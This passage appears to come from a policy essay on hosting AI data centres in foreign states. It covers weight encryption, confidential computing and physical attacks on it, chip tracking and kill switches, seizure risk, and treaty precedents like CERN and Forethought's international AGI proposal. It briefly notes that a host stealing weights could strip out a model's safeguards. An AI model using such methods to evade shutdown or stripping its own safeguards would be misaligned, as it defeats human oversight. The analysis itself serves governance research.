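Encryption at rest means scrambling stored files so that nobody can read them without a key. A developer can hold the key in its home state and release it to the machines only when they start up. A host that seized the disks would have 4 terabytes of unreadable data. The developer could refuse to release the key again within seconds, without help from anyone on site.

Weights are harder to protect while they are in use. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic says that methods for computing on encrypted weights are not yet practical at the scale and speed AI needs, so the machines have to decrypt them fully. A site that serves customers around the clock therefore always has usable weights in memory.

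Working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a host that forced an operator out by cutting the electricity would destroy the only readable copies of the model weights on the site. A host that wanted the model would have to keep the machines running and get control of them before the developer reacted.

The developer can make this harder by requiring each machine to get fresh approval from the home state every hour or so, and to erase its memory if none arrives. But a broken undersea cable would then shut down the site too. Local staff could also go to prison if they erase evidence that a court has ordered them to preserve.

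Inference sites are more exposed than training clusters, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users. Inference sites are often in rented or shared data centres, and the same weights stay in place through millions of requests. Training clusters are usually more tightly controlled, though they may hold unreleased models.

### Confidential computing and its limits

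Confidential computing is the main attempt to protect weights while they are in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current version that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia's AI chips. The processor encrypts its working memory with keys that the data centre's software never holds. The system also encrypts the links between the processor and the AI chips, and between the AI chips themselves.

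Before the developer sends anything secret, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. The developer checks this record from abroad and releases the weights only if it shows the expected software. A dishonest administrator on site should then be unable to read the weights, even with full control of the ordinary software.

The protection is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In 2025 researchers published two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from protected memory using a device attached to the hardware. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also defeats the attestation of Nvidia's chips, because the attestation relies on the processor's protections. Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. *TEE.fail* (Intel, 2025) repeats this position for Intel's newer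 processors.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the memory encryption inside the processor, so a software update won't be enough. The paper also notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack this way. Guards help against burglars, but not if the host seizes the data centre, because they would then take their orders from the host.

### Which attackers can a site stop?

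The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defined five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, extortion, armed break-ins and "military takeover". But most of its analysis of states assumes that a foreign government is stealing the weights in secret. It does warn that weights will be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil.

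According to the draft standard, a site at Level 5 (SL5), the top of the scale, could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions, with budgets of up to $1 billion. The standard aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. An operator can't add the protections at short notice, because they affect how it builds the site, buys the chips and vets the staff.

Several of these requirements are harder to meet in a foreign country. The standard calls physical security the foundation for everything else, and its construction rules come from American intelligence facilities. It also says that developers may need a government's help to vet staff well enough. An American developer would presumably want help from its own government, and the host might object to American officials vetting people on its territory. At the Abu Dhabi campus, where the host's national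 security adviser controls the builder, a developer that wanted SL5 would need its own inspectors on the site before the walls were built.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about timing. It says developers could build SL5 sites for inference today with proven technology, including links that physically restrict data to one direction. The tradeoff is limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends such sites for national security and emergency response, which are much narrower uses than serving half the world's population from one campus.

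Ordinary sites are less secure than this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It adds that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers, although nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights as of December 2025.

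Whether a host could get the model weights probably depends on preparation. If it sent in the police without warning and the developer was ready to revoke the keys, the host would most likely end up with encrypted disks. If it had spent months getting secret access through the landlord, the building work or local employees, its chances would be much better, and it might not need to seize anything.

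A host that stole the weights could run the model and strip out its safeguards, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns. But the theft may be worth less to the host than the model cost to train. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, and most of the companies that make those Chinese models let anyone download their best ones. Stealing a released model would therefore put the host roughly half a year ahead of what it could download for free, though an unreleased model would be worth more.

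### How useful are seized chips?

An AI chip still works after someone else takes it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Buyers would have been unlikely to keep paying for the chips if they didn't work without the manufacturer's approval.

The models themselves provide further evidence. Before training, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers in a pattern that depends partly on the type of chip, and some of that pattern survives training. The researcher Will Depue found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts, in six models from four Chinese companies, according to Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets*. For one of them, Depue reproduced 445 rows of the starting weights exactly on a Blackwell chip but could not do so on an older H100. The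 method also correctly identified the chips used for 24 models whose hardware was already public. It can't show where the chips were, so the companies may have rented some of this computing abroad, with full support from the manufacturer.

Chip failures alone would not quickly ruin a seized cluster. If 5 to 10 percent of the chips failed each year and the host could not repair or replace any of them, 73 to 86 percent would still work after three years.

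Skilled people are probably the scarcer resource. The operator would take its management software and passwords with it, and the host's engineers would have to rebuild the system that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. China has many people who can do this, and the UAE has some at G42. A host with few such people might get some small clusters running but never manage a large training run. The earlier assumption that a host gets half the value of a seized campus therefore seems reasonable for the UAE but too generous for most countries.

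### Location checks

The United States is close to requiring exporters to track advanced chips abroad. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed the bill, though it has passed a defence bill every year for decades. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of exported chips.

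Periodic audits might be enough. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes the version of the act that a House committee passed in March, which lists on-site audits or inventories among the acceptable methods and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a smuggler who knew when the inspectors were coming could prepare.

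The most promising automatic method of locating a chip is to time a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, compared this method with satellite positioning, video inspections and others. Only signal timing and physical inspection met all their criteria, Tavenner reports. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. But CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

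The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the proposed requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia has since moved towards conceding the point. On 30 November it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. It has not given a start date, but the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

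None of this would do much about a seizure, because the chips wouldn't have moved. If the host seized a campus in Abu Dhabi, a location check would still correctly show the chips there. Tracking would help only if the host later sold the chips to a buyer in another country who connected them to the network.

### Could someone switch the chips off?

Remote disabling would matter far more, because a host gains little by seizing chips that no longer work. The usual proposal is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a signed renewal from the manufacturer or a government.

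Nvidia's chips apparently have nothing like this. When Nvidia announced the monitoring software in December 2025, it said its chips have no kill switches or backdoors and that the software can only read data. TechSpot concluded that Nvidia could detect a chip in a prohibited location but could not turn it off.

The Chip Security Act would not change that. The text quoted in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* provides only that nobody may read the Act as requiring kill switches. Its supporters say it forbids them, but under that wording a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and a different law could require one.

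Opponents worry about security and trust. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that even location checks would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that depend on the chips. This seems a bit overstated for a timing signal, but it is a serious objection to a kill switch. Anyone who stole the signing key, or bribed someone who had it, might be able to shut down data centres in dozens of countries at once, including the United States if the same chips were sold there.

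A host would also have to trust Washington never to use the switch in an unrelated quarrel, which would be hard after the order to Anthropic in June. A former congressman makes the commercial argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). After Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998, foreign manufacturers developed "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. The article says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and blames American controls for creating the opening. Huawei would surely have grown without those controls, but a kill switch in American chips would give buyers a strong reason to choose Huawei's instead.

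For most developers, control over keys is the better tool. It protects the weights, the asset whose loss would hurt them most, and does not interfere with the host's own chips. However, it does not stop the host from erasing everything and running a downloaded model on the hardware.

### A seizure compared with 24 months' notice

| | Sudden seizure | Exit on 24 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The copy abroad survives; the developer has to revoke the keys in time | The developer moves them and erases the site's copy |
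| Training | Stops until the developer finds other chips | Finishes, or moves between runs |
| Customers | Some lose service or data | They have time to move |
| Chips | The host keeps them | The operator wears out the old ones and ships the newer ones |
| Building and power connection | The host keeps them | The operator sells them or hands them over on agreed terms |

With two years' notice, the operator may need to move few of its chips. Suppose it paid $18 billion for them two years before the notice, and they lose their value evenly over five years. They are worth $10.8 billion when the notice arrives and $3.6 billion when it expires. The operator recovers most of that $7.2 billion difference by continuing to use the chips, provided the host keeps the power on and doesn't block repairs. It would send new chips to other sites.

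There is less worth taking on the site each month, so a host that plans to break its word has a reason to do so early. A commercial operator would want a handover clause like Estonia's and a written promise that customs will let its racks out during the notice period. It would also be wise to keep its encryption keys abroad from the first day.

A 120-day wind-down, like the one in Bahrain's law, would give an operator about enough time for the move of 50,000 chips described above. The 320,000 chips in a one-gigawatt data center would fill more than 4,400 racks, and the same crew would need over seven months just to pack them. The operator would also have to find another gigawatt of power before it could reinstall them.

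## Can consent be made harder to withdraw, and should it be?

Replacing a gigawatt site takes longer than removing its chips. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates that a large data centre takes about 24 months to go from approval to running chips in the United States and about 22 months in the UAE, not counting any delay there from the war with Iran. Finding a site and getting approval could easily add a year. A commercial operator would therefore want roughly three years' notice, compared with the two that Estonia got for a server room. If the notice were a year too short, the delay would cost about $540 million per 100 megawatts, according to the report's financial model.

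A long notice period delays withdrawal only if the host keeps to the agreement, so an operator also needs other safeguards in case the host cuts the power without notice.

| Safeguard | Termination on notice | Non-renewal | Making the site unworkable | Taking control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long notice | Delays it | Helps only if the host must also announce non-renewal early | No effect | No effect |
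| Approval by parliament | Deters it if parliament must also approve the exit | Little effect | Little effect | Makes it harder to call the agreement void |
| Binding arbitration | Deters it only if the host would be breaking the agreed terms | No effect | Deters it if the operator can prove who was responsible | Raises the likely cost |
| Investments in each other's territory | Deters it | Deters it | Deters it if responsibility is clear | Deters it |
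| Several hosts | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Only replaceable work abroad | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Leaves the chips worth taking |

### How well do these safeguards work?

Parliamentary approval protects an agreement against the claim that a president had no authority to sign it. It doesn't necessarily make leaving harder, because in many countries the government can withdraw from a treaty without asking parliament. South Africa's government tried this in 2016 by giving notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court ruled in 2017 that parliament had to approve the withdrawal first, and the government revoked its notice. A host could write the same requirement into the law that approves a hosting treaty. But if parliament also has to approve each renewal, opponents get a regular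 chance to block it, as the Philippine Senate did in 1991.

Arbitration is usually too slow to stop a power cut. Even an emergency arbitrator under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules for commercial disputes normally has 15 days to rule, and a gigawatt site probably could not run on diesel for that long. An operator could instead ask the host to deposit money with a bank abroad, which would pay the operator as soon as an arbitrator found a breach. The operator would then avoid the long effort to collect that Spain's creditors have faced.

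The economist Oliver Williamson described in 1983 how trading partners can make promises credible by exchanging "hostages", meaning assets that a party loses if it cheats. Emirati investments in American data centres could work this way. In the earlier example of a $30 billion campus, the host with another source of chips gained $2.7 billion by taking the campus. If doing so would also lose it more than that in the United States, it would have no reason to take the campus. However, the host would have to trust Washington not to freeze its American assets for some other reason.

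Using several hosts makes it more likely that at least one will withdraw consent, but much less likely that all will. Going by the rough figures for military bases, an established democracy has about a one-in-ten chance of evicting a foreign force within ten years. If five such hosts decided independently, an operator would have a 41 percent chance of losing at least one site and about a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing all five. Its expected loss would still be 10 percent of capacity, the same as with one host. But no single government could threaten the whole business, and a sixth site in reserve would cover one eviction.

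In practice, host states would not decide independently, since a regional war or a dispute with the United States could affect several at once. Each extra site that holds a model's weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from.

The simplest precaution may be to keep abroad only work that the operator can move or restart quickly. That would include serving customers with a model already on sale, provided their files are also stored elsewhere, but not a half-finished training run on the developer's largest cluster. The host would have less leverage, but the operator would give up much of the Gulf's appeal, which is room and power for very large training clusters.

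### CERN and its two hosts

An international organisation, rather than a company or a foreign state, could hold the site. The host would normally be a member and share in the benefits, and expelling the organisation would mean a dispute with all the other members.

The European particle physics laboratory, CERN, crosses the Swiss-French border near Geneva and operates under host agreements with both countries. Switzerland signed its agreement in 1955, and France signed in 1965 as the laboratory expanded onto French land. Both agreements make CERN's premises inviolable and give the organisation broad immunity from legal process. Swiss host agreements of that period commonly let either side leave on two years' notice, after a year of failed talks about revising the terms. CERN's agreement with Switzerland appears to follow the same pattern, although two years is short notice for an organisation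 with a 27-kilometre underground accelerator.

Neither host has tried to evict CERN, but in 2022, during Europe's energy crisis, the French supplier EDF asked it to use less electricity. CERN stopped its accelerators two weeks early that winter and planned to run them less the following year. The request was reasonable, but it shows that inviolable premises still depend on the local grid.

The other members can also shut a country out without the hosts acting. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, CERN's council decided to let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024. A country that relied on an international AI cluster could lose access the same way.

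CERN's good record is probably due largely to how little a host could gain by seizing it. The laboratory publishes its results, and the accelerator would be useless without the physicists. A shared AI project would be a more tempting target because a host could copy the model weights and run them elsewhere.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Countries that cannot buy reactor fuel on the market can turn to it as a last resort, according to the IAEA's 2015 announcement of the deal. Donors provided $150 million for the reserve.

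The full terms are in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016). Kazakhstan stores up to 60 cylinders of uranium for one euro a year and pays for the electricity, heating and local staff. The IAEA owns the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it.

Kazakh law still applies at the site except where the agreement provides otherwise, and Kazakh regulators are responsible for safety. Their inspectors, the local operator's staff and emergency workers may enter without the IAEA's permission, but the operator must record each visit and report it to the agency. The IAEA can install its own equipment to watch for theft, sabotage or seizure by force. These terms would be a sensible model for an AI site because they give the host a right to inspect, which Luxembourg lacks at Estonia's data embassy, and let the tenant find out when the host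 has used it.

Under the agreement's exit clause, which the IAEA has also published, the deal lasts ten years and renews for ten more unless either side gives at least a year's notice before the term ends. At any other time, Kazakhstan can leave only with the IAEA's consent, or on a year's notice if the IAEA has seriously broken the agreement. Three arbitrators settle any dispute over whether it has. If Kazakhstan's own breach forces the fuel bank to move abroad, Kazakhstan pays for the move, but if Kazakhstan declines to renew, the IAEA pays.

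The agreement took effect on 31 January 2017, so the deadline for stopping the first renewal passed at the end of January 2026. Neither side seems to have given notice. Kazakhstan's ambassador to Slovenia was still promoting the bank in April, according to Kazakhstan Today's *Kazakhstan and Slovenia Expanding Cooperation in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2026). In May, Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed a plan for cooperation until 2036, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev, IAEA Chief Deepen Nuclear Cooperation Amid Kazakhstan’s Atomic Energy Push* (2026). The bank should therefore be secure until January 2037.

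This was a fairly easy test because Kazakhstan mines more uranium than any other country and has little reason to take someone else's. The cylinders also need hardly any electricity, and no country appears to have drawn on the reserve.

The project also needed more than the host's consent. In June 2015, the IAEA's board approved the host agreement and, on the same day, an agreement with Russia on moving nuclear material across Russian territory, according to The Astana Times. An AI project that used American chips would similarly depend on the United States.

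### Forethought's Intelsat model

Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed an international project to build AGI, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone but chose to bring in allies in 1964. The United States started with about 60 percent of the votes, but it also needed some allied votes for important decisions.

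To get this deal quickly, the Americans promised to renegotiate it later. The final agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and, after a transition, ended the American company Comsat's management of the system. Intelsat remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatised in 2001. Its members kept it going partly by changing the terms as American dominance declined. A 99-year lease would make such changes difficult.

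But while Intelsat's members owned the ground stations on their own territory, its expensive shared equipment was in orbit, where no host state could cut the power. An AI project would have to put its shared equipment on some country's territory.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could make most decisions alone. A few major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the project's compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries.

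Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to take over the project after creating AGI. Unlike most of the safeguards discussed so far, this one makes consent easier to withdraw. The note doesn't specify whether one government could use the switches alone. If it could, and each of the nine had a 2 percent chance of misusing them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 17 percent.

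Forethought doubts that the US government would accept the switches. A footnote in its *An international project to develop AGI* suggests that each founding country could instead own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only those, which would limit the damage one government could do. This would work best if each country kept its chips on its own territory, since American guards could stop a foreign government from reaching chips in Texas.

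The proposed treaty text has no withdrawal clause. A founder that wanted to leave would have to claim an implied right to withdraw, and a court might well reject that claim for a joint investment, as in the dispute over the Danube dams. The arrangement would be temporary, though, because the founders would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

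### Dividing the weights

Forethought would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree. It mentions Shamir's Secret Sharing, which can split the encryption key. Software picks a random curve whose equation has six unknown numbers, one of which is the key, and gives each founder one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to work out the equation and recover the key, but five points reveal nothing about it.

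If the founders held equal shares, six of the others could unlock the weights without the United States, even though its 52 percent of the votes would formally let it block a release. The United States would presumably insist that its share be required to unlock them.

More seriously, dividing the key protects only stored weights. Once six governments had agreed to run the model, a usable copy would be in memory at a data centre in some member's territory. If the United States took over that data centre, the other founders would have to rely on the kill switches.

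Sharing the project could also make theft easier, and Forethought accepts that involving more countries could weaken security. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one commenter went further, arguing that a multilateral project might be unable to keep the technology from spreading and that this alone could make the idea undesirable. The reply was that the project could limit its membership, require strong security and give founders only encrypted pieces of the weights. Countries with a share in the project would also have less reason to develop frontier AI themselves.

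Government involvement could also improve security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Security probably depends less on how many countries vote than on how many sites hold decrypted weights. Nine governments sharing two well-guarded sites might protect a model better than one company using twenty rented ones. But Forethought's plan to spread half the compute among the other founders would increase the number of sites.

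Forethought presents all this work as unfinished and doesn't plan to continue it. The author has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because AI research by AI systems now seems less likely to cause a sudden jump in capabilities, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems safe.

### Should a host be able to change its mind?

Investors will accept a lower return if they trust the host to keep its word, so a host that can bind itself gets data centres more cheaply. Continuity also benefits the host's own people, because their banks and hospitals may come to depend on the data centres. A binding commitment can also protect the host from pressure, because a foreign power that wants a data centre gone gains less by pressing a government that cannot expel it. Nasser's broadcasts against foreign bases worked in Libya because its king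 could promise to end the American presence.

The commitment also makes it harder for the host to use the site for blackmail. The Carnegie paper argues that a country with even a few percent of the world's AI compute could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline, and compares this power to that of oil exporters. The paper lists this leverage as a benefit of hosting, but the countries that depend on the compute might see it differently.

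However, a long commitment takes the power to decide away from future voters, and Americans are using that power freely at the moment. New York has a moratorium on permits for large data centres, which the Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) treats as a threat to American leadership. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Emphasize Community Involvement in Data Center Decisions* (2026). The same article cites an official from Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centres, who said that communities must have the right to decide what suits them.

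Barnes (2026), in *If America Doesn't Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*, suggests that technology companies may now look to Latin America for a "more pliant environment". If American voters can stop a data centre they dislike, it is hard to see why Chilean or Brazilian voters should lose that right for decades because an earlier government signed a treaty. The usual answer is that every long-term contract binds later governments, including contracts for toll roads and power stations. That is fair for an ordinary data centre, but less convincing for a site whose purpose could change completely within a few years, for example from answering customers' questions to developing weapons.

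Revocable consent could also be a check on whoever controls very powerful AI. If one company or government got far ahead of everyone else, a host state that could switch off some of the leader's compute might be one of the few outsiders able to slow it down. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a system based on this idea. An international body would control and monitor the compute used for the most advanced AI, and states could stop dangerous activity with collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, by acting alone.

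A host state gets this check on an AI project because it had cheap electricity and quick permits, which don't make its government a good judge of when to stop the project. An authoritarian host might use the check to take over the project itself, and the world would then have another government with very powerful AI and no one to restrain it.

This suggests treating a host's right to shut down a site differently from any right to seize the equipment or weights there. A host that can shut down a data centre, on long notice or immediately in a real emergency, keeps most of its self-government and most of its value as a check, even if it can never take the chips or the weights. The fuel bank agreement comes close to this, because Kazakhstan can decline to host the uranium for another ten years but can never confiscate it. An operator could reasonably accept similar conditions for a data centre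 if the first term were long enough to pay for the building. A host that wanted to use the operator's equipment to build its own AI industry probably would not accept them.

### Allied democracies and the countries left out

Phillips-Robins and colleagues would reduce the risk mainly by choosing different hosts. They want the United States to build more of its AI infrastructure in allied democracies and India, and to avoid relying too heavily on the Gulf. Their reasons are that Gulf governments have close ties to China and may use AI for surveillance, and that Iran has already attacked data centres in the region. They also doubt that the region can supply enough electricity. The Gulf states generated about 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, and the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus alone would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full load.

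The coalition proposed in the Carnegie paper would be a loose network with no formal structure, so it would do little to stop a member from withdrawing and would rely on shared interests to hold it together. The record of military bases gives some support to this approach. But regulators, courts and local voters delay data centres most often in democracies, so an operator in an allied democracy may face less risk of seizure but more risk that its site never opens. The paper's figures show new sites waiting up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands.

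The allies would be taking a risk too. Since June 2026 the United States has cut foreigners off from two leading models and threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad. The Carnegie report, published that June, calls allied worries about American reliability understandable but maintains that American technology and capital are indispensable. They may well be, and that dependence is also a good reason for an ally to want its right of withdrawal in writing.

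Most countries would be outside the coalition, and the report's arguments for hosting also apply to them. It warns that countries without AI infrastructure may lose tax revenue as automation replaces wages, have little say over the rules, and lose access to AI in a crisis. It also discusses the option of steering chips towards coalition members through preferential export rules, which would make all three problems worse for everyone else. Countries that could not get American chips would have more reason to deal with China. Some middle powers are already making their own arrangements, such as a data centre venture between France and the UAE worth more than $30 billion.

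Forethought is more open about this, calling its own list of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It would reserve 10 percent of the project's shares for countries that agreed not to train frontier models outside the project, with half divided equally between countries and half by population. India, with about 18 percent of the world's people, would get around 0.9 percent of the shares. Countries that kept to the rules would also get cheap, restricted access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But they would have no vote unless they joined the project as investors, and because none of its data centres would be on their territory, they could not switch anything off if the members broke that promise.
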